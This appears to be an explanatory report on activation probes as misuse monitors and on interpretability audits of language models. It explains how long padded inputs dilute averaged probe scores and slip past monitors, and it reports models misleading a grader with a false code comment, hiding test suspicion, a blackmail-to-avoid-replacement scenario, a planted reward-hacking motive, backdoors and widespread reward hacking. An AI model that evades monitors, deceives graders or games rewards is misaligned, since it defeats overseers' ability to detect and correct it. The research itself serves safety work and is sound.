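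Short courses for ordinary chatbot users have had conflicting effects. Lincroft and colleagues describe one that explained how a language model works and what its limits are. Afterwards, people accepted wrong recommendations as often as before and ignored more of the right ones. But a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's answers. None of these studies tested training as long as ARENA's week on interpretability, so they can't show whether a substantial course would prevent misuse.

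In the 2024 experiment, Kaur and colleagues expected that people would think more carefully if they could explore a model with interactive tools. The two interactive tools required more effort than the static charts and produced no better answers, and some users complained of clutter. People who were less confident in their answers tended to be right more often. The correlation was weak (−0.25), but it suggests that making an explanation feel easy and convincing is a poor design goal.

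In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warned some participants in red text that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those participants corrected the model's price more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The disadvantage was also absent in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model's. The researchers suspect that the formula had distracted people from looking at the apartment itself.

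Warnings depend on a person or software recognising the unusual case. Software can flag a rare combination of inputs, but it can't identify a shortcut nobody has thought of. Even a correct warning may not be enough, since most of the explanations Adebayo and colleagues tested in 2022 didn't help people who knew which shortcuts to look for.

A company could test its own reviewers with scrambled charts like those in the 2020 survey. In occasional practice cases that affect no customers, it would replace the real explanation with one whose inputs are in the wrong order and record who notices. If hardly anyone does, it would be worth trying more training or a new dashboard, then repeating the test to see whether that helped.

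## Tests of activation probes as monitors

A probe used as a monitor is easier to act on than a SHAP chart, which someone has to interpret. The probe scores each conversation, and software raises an alert when the score is high enough. It is also easier to test, because researchers can run it on labelled conversations and count the mistakes. In tests published in 2026, Google DeepMind and the AI developer Reflection AI found that probes could detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as some language models, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. But the probes' accuracy varied greatly with the kind of text.

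### How a probe turns activations into an alert

An engineer trains a probe on labelled texts and the activations they produce at one layer. Bau Lab's *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability*, a university tutorial, gives the example of a probe for negative sentiment and the sentence "This movie was terrible". The probe reads layer 8, where each token has 768 activations. A linear probe multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results:

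token score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b

Here the x's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. A standard formula turns the score into a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 becomes 50 per cent and a score of 4 becomes 98 per cent. Training adjusts the weights and the constant to make the following penalty as small as possible across all the labelled examples:

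penalty = −ln(probability given to the correct label)

A probe that gives the correct label a probability of 98 per cent has a penalty of 0.02. If the probability is only 2 per cent, the penalty is 3.9, so confident mistakes affect the weights most.

A text has many tokens and therefore many scores, which the probe has to combine into one. This step is known as pooling, and the simplest version is an average:

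text score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

Finally, the engineer chooses a threshold, and the monitor flags every text that scores above it. A lower threshold raises recall but also raises the false positive rate.

### Why averaging fails on long inputs

Averaging token scores works well on short texts but can miss a harmful request in a long one. Suppose that each token of a harmful request scores 5, each harmless token scores −1, and the monitor flags any text with an average above 0. A harmful request of 50 tokens has an average of 5, so the monitor flags it. If the user adds 250 tokens of harmless text, the average falls to 0 and the monitor no longer flags it. If the user instead adds 900,000 tokens of computer code, the average is almost exactly −1, which is the average for code with no harmful request.

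In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. They trained probes only on fairly short prompts and conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on very long prompts, made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe with average pooling missed 14 per cent of the short harmful prompts and 99 per cent of the long ones.

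An attention probe uses a weighted average, so that suspicious tokens can count for more:

text score = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ) ÷ (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Each v is a token's score and each a is its weight, which the probe also computes from the activations. Kramár and colleagues first pass the activations through a small neural network, then add together the results from several sets of weights, called heads. The weights are of limited help, since 50 harmful tokens among 900,000 harmless ones would each need 18,000 times the weight of a harmless token to make up half of the total weight. The attention probe still missed 88 per cent of the long attacks.

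The researchers' MultiMax probe drops the average and takes the highest score that each head gives to any token:

text score = highest score from head 1 + highest score from head 2 + …

Harmless text can no longer dilute the signal, but each additional token increases the chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.05 per cent for a 500-token prompt and 59 per cent for a 900,000-token prompt. MultiMax missed 0.4 per cent of the long attacks but flagged 7.8 per cent of the long harmless prompts.

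Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise for further tests, a probe that computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. One odd token is less likely to cause an alert because its neighbours usually pull the average down, but a harmful sentence can still cause an alert by filling a whole window.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
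|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Selected probe (highest ten-token window) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the training chips' memory. A better pooling formula gave nearly the same accuracy without that expense.

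*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, proposed taking the highest value of a running average of the probe's scores, with recent tokens weighted most. In the Gemini tests, this method caught almost all the long attacks but flagged 14 per cent of long harmless prompts and 75 per cent of harmless conversations about security. The right pooling method therefore depends partly on how much harmless traffic resembles the attacks.

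Kramár and colleagues rank the monitors by a single weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all traffic is harmless, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. The linear probe's error by this measure is 6.2 per cent, and a team that looked only at that figure would not notice that the probe misses nearly every long attack.

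### Combining a probe with a language model

The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor and 3.7 per cent for the smaller Flash Lite. One passage of the paper ranks a closely related probe above all the language models, but in the main results Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro rank above it. Running the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model.

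A cascade makes use of both. It has two thresholds for the probe's score:

- Below the lower threshold, the cascade treats the prompt as harmless.
- Above the upper threshold, it treats the prompt as harmful.
- Between them, it asks the language model to decide.

Combining the probe with Flash in this way gave a lower error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, but sending many more made the results worse.

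Flash is the better monitor, but the cheaper probe can still improve on its results, probably because the two make different mistakes. The probe missed 2 per cent of attacks disguised with known tricks, compared with 9 per cent for Flash, and flagged half as many short, harmless security questions. But Flash missed only 14 per cent of conversations that became harmful over several turns, while the probe missed 26 per cent. When the probe is very confident, its classification can be more reliable than Flash's.

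The size of the improvement is uncertain because most of the results have overlapping error bars and the researchers chose the best settings using the test data. They argue that this does little harm because they varied only one quantity. The saving in compute is much better established than the gain in accuracy, since it follows mainly from how rarely the cascade uses the language model.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that probes work well as the first stage of a cascade. Their linear probes were about as accurate as a separate classifier 2 per cent as large as the monitored model, and they needed almost no extra computation. Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers++ and OpenAI's layered monitoring of its internal traffic also start with probes.

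In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Joshua Engels, who also worked on the Gemini probes, advises using a language model rather than a probe for most classification tasks. A company with a few thousand conversations a day could probably afford to check them all with a language model. To change what the monitor detects, it could rewrite a prompt instead of collecting new examples and training another probe.

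### Reflection AI's monitor for agents

The Gemini probes classify each user input once. An AI agent may work through hundreds of steps, reading files and running commands, and only a few may be harmful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for such sessions. It produces a new score at every token while the company's model, Beam, is working.

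Iris uses the activations from one layer of Beam. It compresses each token's 5,120 activations to 64 numbers and passes them to a small recurrent network, which updates a memory of the session at each token. A score can therefore reflect earlier messages as well as the current token. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with about 500 billion in Beam.

The training data came from 52,387 sessions. Just over half were from deployment, and a third were synthetic. In the synthetic sessions, one AI model repeatedly tried to persuade another to carry out a cyberattack in a test environment. Two outside companies supplied the rest of the data.

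A language model divided each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A language model then answered a fixed set of questions about Reflection's cyber policy to label each chunk harmful or harmless. A chunk received no label if uncertain answers left both labels possible. This produced about a million labelled chunks for training.

The researchers compared Iris with three language models used as text monitors, including Kimi K3. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5 per cent of the harmless sessions in a separate validation set, and then ran the monitors on new sessions:

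| Result at the 5 per cent setting | Iris | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

Iris caught many more harmful chunks than Kimi K3 but hardly any more harmful sessions. This can happen because a monitor needs to flag only one chunk to catch a session. Iris is much better at finding where the harm occurs, but a company that only wants to know which sessions to review would gain little accuracy from it at this setting. At a stricter setting, which allowed 1 per cent of harmless validation sessions to be flagged, Iris caught 80 per cent of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 65 per cent.

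Part of the gap on chunks is because Iris also flagged more harmless chunks. To allow for this, the researchers used a measure that combines recall across all thresholds that keep the false positive rate below 10 per cent. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect monitor. Iris scored 0.88 on chunks and Kimi K3 scored 0.78, so the extra alerts don't explain the whole gap.

The source of the labels also favours Iris. The same procedure labelled the training and test sessions, so Iris was trained on a million examples of how that procedure applies the policy. Kimi K3 had only a written version of the policy and made one quick judgement on each chunk, although it could see the preceding conversation. The comparison shows that a specialised probe can beat a general-purpose model used in this way, but not that Iris is better than the labelling procedure or a careful human reviewer.

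Iris also lost most of its advantage on isolated requests. The researchers tested the monitors on 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless security questions from a public collection, using the same thresholds as before. Iris caught 79 per cent of the harmful requests and flagged 5.7 per cent of the harmless questions, while Kimi K3 caught 76 per cent and flagged 2.9 per cent. On the measure for low false positive rates, Iris scored 0.87, Kimi K3 0.88 and the other two language models 0.89. For a chatbot that mostly answers single questions, a text monitor may be the better choice.

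None of these tests, on Gemini or on Beam, shows that a probe can stop a determined attacker who adapts to it.

### What it costs to run Iris

The researchers estimate that Iris needs about 0.7 million arithmetic operations per token. A model of Kimi K3's size needs about 208 billion for each new token it reads. Iris's effect on a live service is more noticeable than one would expect from the first figure, partly because the server holds back each token until its score arrives.

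Reflection measured this with Beam running on four GPUs for 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of the GPUs, the service produced 4.8 per cent less text, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With a fifth GPU for the probe, total output fell by only 0.6 per cent, but output per GPU fell by about 20 per cent. Sharing looks cheaper for a company that can accept the longer wait.

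The team left prefix caching on, and every completed request still received valid scores. The server had a separate store for the probe's memory, which is presumably how Iris avoids the gap that ProbeX found in other monitors. Reflection has published instructions for adding the probe to SGLang and vLLM.

### Similar designs at Goodfire and OpenAI

Two other companies described probes in autumn 2026. In October, Lubana and colleagues at Goodfire published *Training and deploying production cyber monitors on Kimi K3*. Alfano and colleagues note that it explains how to build probes into an inference server, but that Goodfire has not released the code.

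In November, Makelov and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*. According to Alfano and colleagues, OpenAI's design passes activations through a small neural network, then combines the tokens with an attention formula like the one used for Gemini. It also adds a decay term, which presumably makes older tokens count for less. OpenAI's labels apply to a whole turn of the conversation, while the Gemini probe's labels apply to the whole input and Reflection's to a chunk.

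Alfano and colleagues also trained a probe with simple attention pooling on their own data. It performed clearly worse than Iris, catching 88 per cent of harmful chunks but flagging 17 per cent of harmless ones. The comparison suggests that a running memory helps when a monitor has to find the harmful part of a long session. It isn't a test of OpenAI's or Google's probes, because the labels and pooling details differ.

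### How many alerts are right

A monitor with high recall and few false positives can still produce mostly false alarms, because harmful use is rare. The share of correct alerts depends on three quantities:

share correct = (recall × harmful sessions) ÷ (recall × harmful sessions + false positive rate × harmless sessions)

Suppose that a coding service handles a million sessions and one in a thousand is harmful. On Reflection's test sessions, Iris caught 94.1 per cent of harmful sessions at its looser setting and 80.2 per cent at its stricter one. On SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, it flagged 0.56 and 0.09 per cent of harmless sessions. Putting these rates together gives:

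| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions caught | 941 | 802 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 59 | 198 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5,594 | 899 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 14% | 47% |

The stricter setting misses 139 more harmful sessions but avoids almost 4,700 false alarms, which may be worthwhile if a human reviews every alert. The looser setting may be better if the alerts go to a language model acting as a second monitor, because the model would have to read only about 6,500 of the million sessions.

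The recall and false positive rates come from different sets of sessions, so the results are only illustrative. On Reflection's own test set, which includes many harmless sessions that are hard to tell from harmful ones, Iris flagged 5.44 per cent of harmless sessions at the looser setting and 0.98 per cent at the stricter one. At those rates, only about 2 per cent of alerts would be correct at the looser setting and 8 per cent at the stricter one. A security company whose customers legitimately test for weaknesses should probably expect results closer to these.

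The rate of 0.09 per cent is also uncertain because it is based on only three flagged sessions out of 3,217. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.27 per cent, which would make between 23 and 72 per cent of the alerts correct. A company could get a better estimate by running the probe on its own traffic without acting on the alerts and having people check a sample of the alerts.

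### Recognising the situation instead of the act

A probe may recognise that a conversation is suspicious without detecting what the model is doing in it. Alfano and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of probe in two ways. One version had a label for every chunk, while the other had a single label for the whole session. They repeated the comparison with three training settings. In one of them, the scores on the measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 were:

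| What the probe had to identify | Trained on chunk labels | Trained on session labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Harmful requests | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Harmful actions or answers by the model | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The other two settings gave the same pattern. Session labels made the probe slightly better at recognising harmful sessions and much worse at locating the harm within them. Such a probe could recognise harmful sessions by detecting that the topic is breaking into a company's network, but then it would give similar scores to a model that helps and one that refuses.

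Iris may have a milder form of this problem, even though it was trained on chunk labels. At the looser setting, it flagged 0.8 per cent of chunks in entirely harmless sessions and 21 per cent of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful sessions. The researchers inspected these alerts and many of the chunks seemed to be harmful, so some of the apparent mistakes are labelling errors. They don't say how many, so it is unclear how much Iris reacts to a chunk's surroundings instead of its content.

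The distinction between detecting a situation and predicting an action matters most for a probe that is meant to stop an agent before it acts. Just before an action, the agent's activations contain a lot of information about the situation, such as the user's request and the files the agent has opened. If bad actions are common in some situations and rare in others, a probe can seem to predict the action when it only detects the situation. In MacDiarmid's test, for example, the year in the prompt determined whether the model was supposed to write insecure code, so a probe only had to distinguish the two years to succeed.

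A better test would compare cases in which the model behaved well with cases in which it behaved badly in the same situation. A probe that detects only the situation would give both groups about the same scores. Engineers can easily create such cases by running the same prompt many times, provided that the model's behaviour varies.

The timing of alerts also affects whether a monitor can prevent harm. In about two thirds of the 2,828 harmful test sessions, Iris raised its first alert before or during the first harmful chunk. In 28 per cent the alert came later, and in 6 per cent it never came. The 94 per cent recall for sessions therefore includes many in which the alert came only after some harm had occurred or the user had made a harmful request.

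### Whether sparse autoencoders make better detectors

SAE features seem a natural starting point for a probe because each one is supposed to represent a single concept. A probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of unlabelled numbers, and people should be able to see what it relies on. But an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so it can lose information that a plain linear probe would use.

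Probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features have mostly given disappointing results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared them with ordinary methods on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples, wrong labels or a distribution shift. The SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve the results.

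Two studies from companies reached more favourable conclusions. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that SAE-based methods outperformed probes on raw activations when computing for monitoring was limited. When more was available, it recommended prompted probing, in which the engineer adds a question about the monitored property to the text before recording the activations. This shifts some of the classification from the probe to the model, but processing the question takes extra computing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* also reports that SAE probes trained on synthetic data worked much better on real data than other probes.

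SAEs may therefore help with some tasks, especially under distribution shift, but a linear probe is the sensible first choice because it takes little effort to train. An SAE is worth the extra work only if it outperforms the probe.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried to detect harmful text without labelled examples. They selected individual neurons in open-weight models by studying what activates them and how they affect the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels. They could be useful for detecting a new kind of misuse before anyone has collected examples.

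An SAE can also help find faults in a probe's training data. In 2024, researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread noticed an SAE feature that responded to the formatting of academic papers. This formatting was more common in the harmless examples in their synthetic training data, so classifiers had learned to treat it as a sign of safety. The flaw affected classifiers built on raw activations as well as those built on SAE features, but the researchers found it through the SAE.

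### Routine work and expert judgement

Training a probe is now fairly routine. An engineer with labelled examples and access to activations can use an open library such as lmprobe, whose developers want to make it easy to build and run text classifiers for simple purposes, such as detecting chatbot misuse.

Software can also do much of the design work. Reflection tried 648 combinations of layer, pooling method and training settings and used validation data to select one. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the best, though the choice of design mattered far more than the starting point. They also used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 designs, and it found a probe about as good as their own. They still had to choose what it should optimise, check its results on other data and correct the tests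 when it exploited weaknesses in them.

Labelling is harder to automate, even when a language model applies the labels. Somebody has to decide when a security test becomes an attack and check for patterns like the academic formatting. Reflection's text monitors needed 42 detailed questions to describe its policy. When real examples are scarce, the engineer also has to decide how to make up for the shortage. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that with only a few positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than keeping the two groups equal. Positive examples written by a language model also helped, up to a point.

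Setting a threshold takes one line of code, but the result can be very different from what the engineer intended. Reflection set its looser threshold to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless validation sessions. On new sessions from different sources, the same threshold gave these results:

| Source of sessions | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attacks | 97.8% | 2.5% |
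| Deployment data | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan (outside supplier) | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake (outside supplier) | 98.1% | 9.6% |
| SWE-chat (harmless sessions only) | – | 0.6% |

The Gray Swan figure for harmless sessions is very imprecise, but the range is wide even allowing for that. A team has to choose the threshold for its own traffic and decide how many missed attacks it would accept to avoid interrupting one customer.

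Tests for distribution shift require the most judgement, because the team has to guess how future inputs will differ from its training data. The linear probe for Gemini would have looked acceptable to anyone who tested it only on short attacks. Reflection found a similar weakness when it trained a version of Iris on only synthetic sessions. On the measure for low false positive rates, this version scored 0.94 on new synthetic sessions but only 0.70 on deployment and supplier data. Replacing some of the synthetic training sessions with deployment and supplier examples raised the second score to 0.84 and barely changed the first.

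A probe also depends on the activations of one particular model and on one definition of harm, so a company that replaces its model has to retrain the probe, reset the threshold and repeat the tests. A script can do most of the retraining, but someone who knows both the product and how probes fail has to decide whether the old test cases still resemble current traffic.

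## Case reports of debugging and auditing

A probe detects a property that an engineer has already chosen. Debugging often starts earlier, when a model has done something strange and nobody knows what to look for. Auditors start with even less information, because they look for faults that may not have appeared yet, usually before the model's release. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and academic groups published several accounts of debugging and auditing with tools that read a model's activations or weights.

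These accounts are hard to compare because some concern planted faults and others natural ones. Researchers who plant a fault know what it is, so they can count how often investigators find it with and without a tool, but a planted fault may be unusually easy to find. Nobody knows the right answer in advance for a natural fault, and companies are more likely to publish investigations that succeeded. Those reports also don't show whether somebody would have found the same fault by reading transcripts.

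### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026 Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which presents a tool that describes activations in ordinary prose. The tool is built from two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activations for one token at one layer and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and produces an estimate of the original activations. If the estimate is close, the paragraphs must have contained much of the information in the activations.

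Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes four steps:

1. Engineers run the original model over a large body of text and record its activations at one layer.
2. Another language model summarises what a model would need to keep track of at the end of each passage. The engineers train the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.
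3. The verbaliser then writes its own descriptions. It gets a higher reward the closer the reconstructor comes to the original activations.
4. At the same time, the engineers train the reconstructor on the new descriptions to reduce its error.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat many times. The researchers measure progress with this formula:

variation explained = 1 − (average error of the reconstruction ÷ average error of always guessing the mean activations)

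A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. The summaries in step 2 bring the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure does not directly reward true or even readable descriptions. When the researchers left out step 2 in early experiments, some verbalisers produced garbled text while their scores improved. They therefore tested whether the finished tools relied on a private code between the two copies. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

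The descriptions still contain made-up claims. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for repeated themes and give little weight to single statements. They could measure these error rates only for claims that can be checked against the text, not for the more interesting claims about what the model was planning or suspected.

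### What the tool found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

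The signal persisted, so the researchers suspected the training data. If somebody had translated the prompts of foreign-language examples into English but left the answers untranslated, the model would have learned to guess each user's "real" language. They searched the data and found such examples.

This is good evidence about a natural fault, because the investigation found a cause that people could confirm without the NLA. It is weaker evidence that they needed the NLA to find it, because an engineer who saw Russian answers to English questions might have searched the training data for the same pattern straight away. Nobody ran that investigation for comparison.

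In a second case, the auditors gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

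The researchers checked this with an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active from the original question onwards and outweighed a feature for the calculator's 92, which confirms where the answer came from. The conclusion about deception depends much more on the NLA and on the researchers' reading of a few descriptions.

Researchers can also test descriptions by changing them. Given a line about a carrot that ends in "grab it", Opus 4.6 completes the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit", and the descriptions mention a rabbit before the model starts that line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme as intended about half the time, though some of the new lines were odd. This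 is evidence that the description was related to the model's plan.

The audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, revealed a more worrying case. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros (small programs that automate steps). It used one anyway and added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written reasoning did not mention. A person reading the code could have caught the false line without any special tool, but the NLA added evidence about the line's purpose, which matters when a team must decide whether a fault is carelessness or cheating.

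### Suspicion that the model does not mention

Pre-release tests are less informative if a model recognises them and changes its behaviour. Some models mention in their written reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. Anthropic used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 represented this suspicion without mentioning it.

The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and obtained a description for each one. A language model then judged whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with it 97 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives these results:

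- 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public test of programming ability, showed signs of suspicion.
- In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16 per cent, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test.
- In ordinary conversations on claude.ai, the figure was below 1 per cent.

One description is enough to flag a response, so the percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled. They are useful for comparing tests, but don't measure how often the model actually suspects something.

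Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not directly verify the suspicion, so they checked whether the measured rate changed as expected. Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised the rate, and steering it away lowered it. Rewriting test questions to sound like ordinary requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 tests, though some of the differences were too small to be reliable.

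The measurement failed on a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, partly because it was applied to only 50 randomly sampled tokens, a small part of a long response. But even the tokens next to an open statement of suspicion produced descriptions that didn't mention it. Failing to find something with an NLA is therefore weak evidence that it is absent.

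The researchers acknowledge that simpler methods might detect the same suspicion, such as training a probe, or showing the model the transcript afterwards and asking whether it came from a test. They prefer the NLA because a model might answer dishonestly, or notice clues that it had not put together at the time. These reasons are sensible, but a comparison on the same transcripts would be more persuasive.

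### An auditor looking for a planted motive

Anthropic compared auditors with and without an NLA on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a planted fault. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these mistakes and hide that it was doing so.

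The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the Haiku model and use various tools. To win, it had to establish in its report that the Haiku model knew its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won between 12 and 15 per cent of the time. Auditors without one won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as an SAE.

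This is a large relative improvement, but the success rate is still low. If each audit had a 13 per cent chance of success with the NLA and 3 per cent without it, a company that ran ten independent audits would have a 75 per cent chance of at least one success with the NLA and 26 per cent without it. In practice, the audits might all fail for the same reason, and someone would still have to recognise the right report among the wrong ones.

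Several details of the experiment favoured the NLA or limit what it showed:

- The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located the concept of reward-model errors. NLAs trained at a later layer didn't mention the concept at all. In a real audit, nobody would know in advance which layer to choose.
- They extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model. The old rules had undervalued such evidence, so the change was reasonable, but it helped auditors with an NLA.
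- The NLA helped auditors connect the odd habits to a motive. It didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.
- Auditors who could search only the first stage of the training data did well by searching for terms such as "reward model", and the NLA gave them no further advantage.

The results still differ from those of Karvonen and colleagues, whose agents predicted a model's behaviour no better with activation tools than with transcripts. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A transcript is good evidence of what a model will do next, but it contains little evidence of a motive the model was trained to hide.

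The computing power required also limits how companies can use the tool. The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B, an open model of moderate size, took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every token it examines, so describing a 10,000-token transcript in full would take about 5 million. This is practical for a few suspicious conversations, but not for monitoring all of a service's traffic.

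### Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original

A company that fine-tunes an open model, or downloads a version that someone else has fine-tuned, can often obtain the original too. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show how much the comparison can reveal. They ran both versions of a model over 10,000 random web texts and calculated:

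difference = activations after fine-tuning − activations before fine-tuning

The researchers averaged the difference at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. They converted these averages into the words they most resembled, and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. One model had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The words most similar to its difference included "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model's response included "a cozy cat coffee".

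The experiment covered 33 models fine-tuned to learn things such as false facts, bad medical advice and secret words. An agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had learned. When given the activation differences, it did more than twice as well at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only question the models, and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details.

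The planted lessons were probably easy to read because every fine-tuning example shared a theme, which the model then carried into everything it processed. When the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, the trace mostly disappeared, though in some cases the model also learned the lesson less well. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that models with planted faults may be unrealistic substitutes for models that acquire faults in ordinary training. Their method is still a quick way to check narrowly fine-tuned models, and many deployers use such models. Auditors would learn little from a clean result on a model whose training mixed many kinds of data.

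The same warning applies to a method that Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, published in November 2026. They compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models. A neuron is a unit in the MLP part of a layer, and finding one takes no extra training, unlike finding an SAE feature. The planted faults included backdoors (bad behaviour set off by a secret trigger) and general bad behaviour caused by narrow training. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

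Their other case is closer to a fault that a company might overlook. Developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and measure success by how far its score falls on questions about the subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone this treatment for cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so the models would pass the ordinary test even though someone could still recover the knowledge. Nobody planted this failure, and examining the neurons helped to show how it worked.

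### Reward hacking, a common natural fault

Natural faults are usually too rare to support a proper comparison. Reward hacking, an exception, means earning a reward in training, or a high score on a test, without doing what the developers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) examined three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common tests for agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts.

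These rates depend on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory when instructed to solve the problem, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. Reasoning about what hidden tests cover isn't necessarily cheating.

Goodfire computed an average difference in activations from simple, artificial code examples to find an internal signal of reward hacking. They then searched internet text for the passages that activated the signal most strongly. One passage was about computer chips designed to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use, and another was about an image-processing system that hid information it would need later. The signal evidently responds to the general idea of gaming a measure, so it is less likely to reflect a quirk of the code examples.

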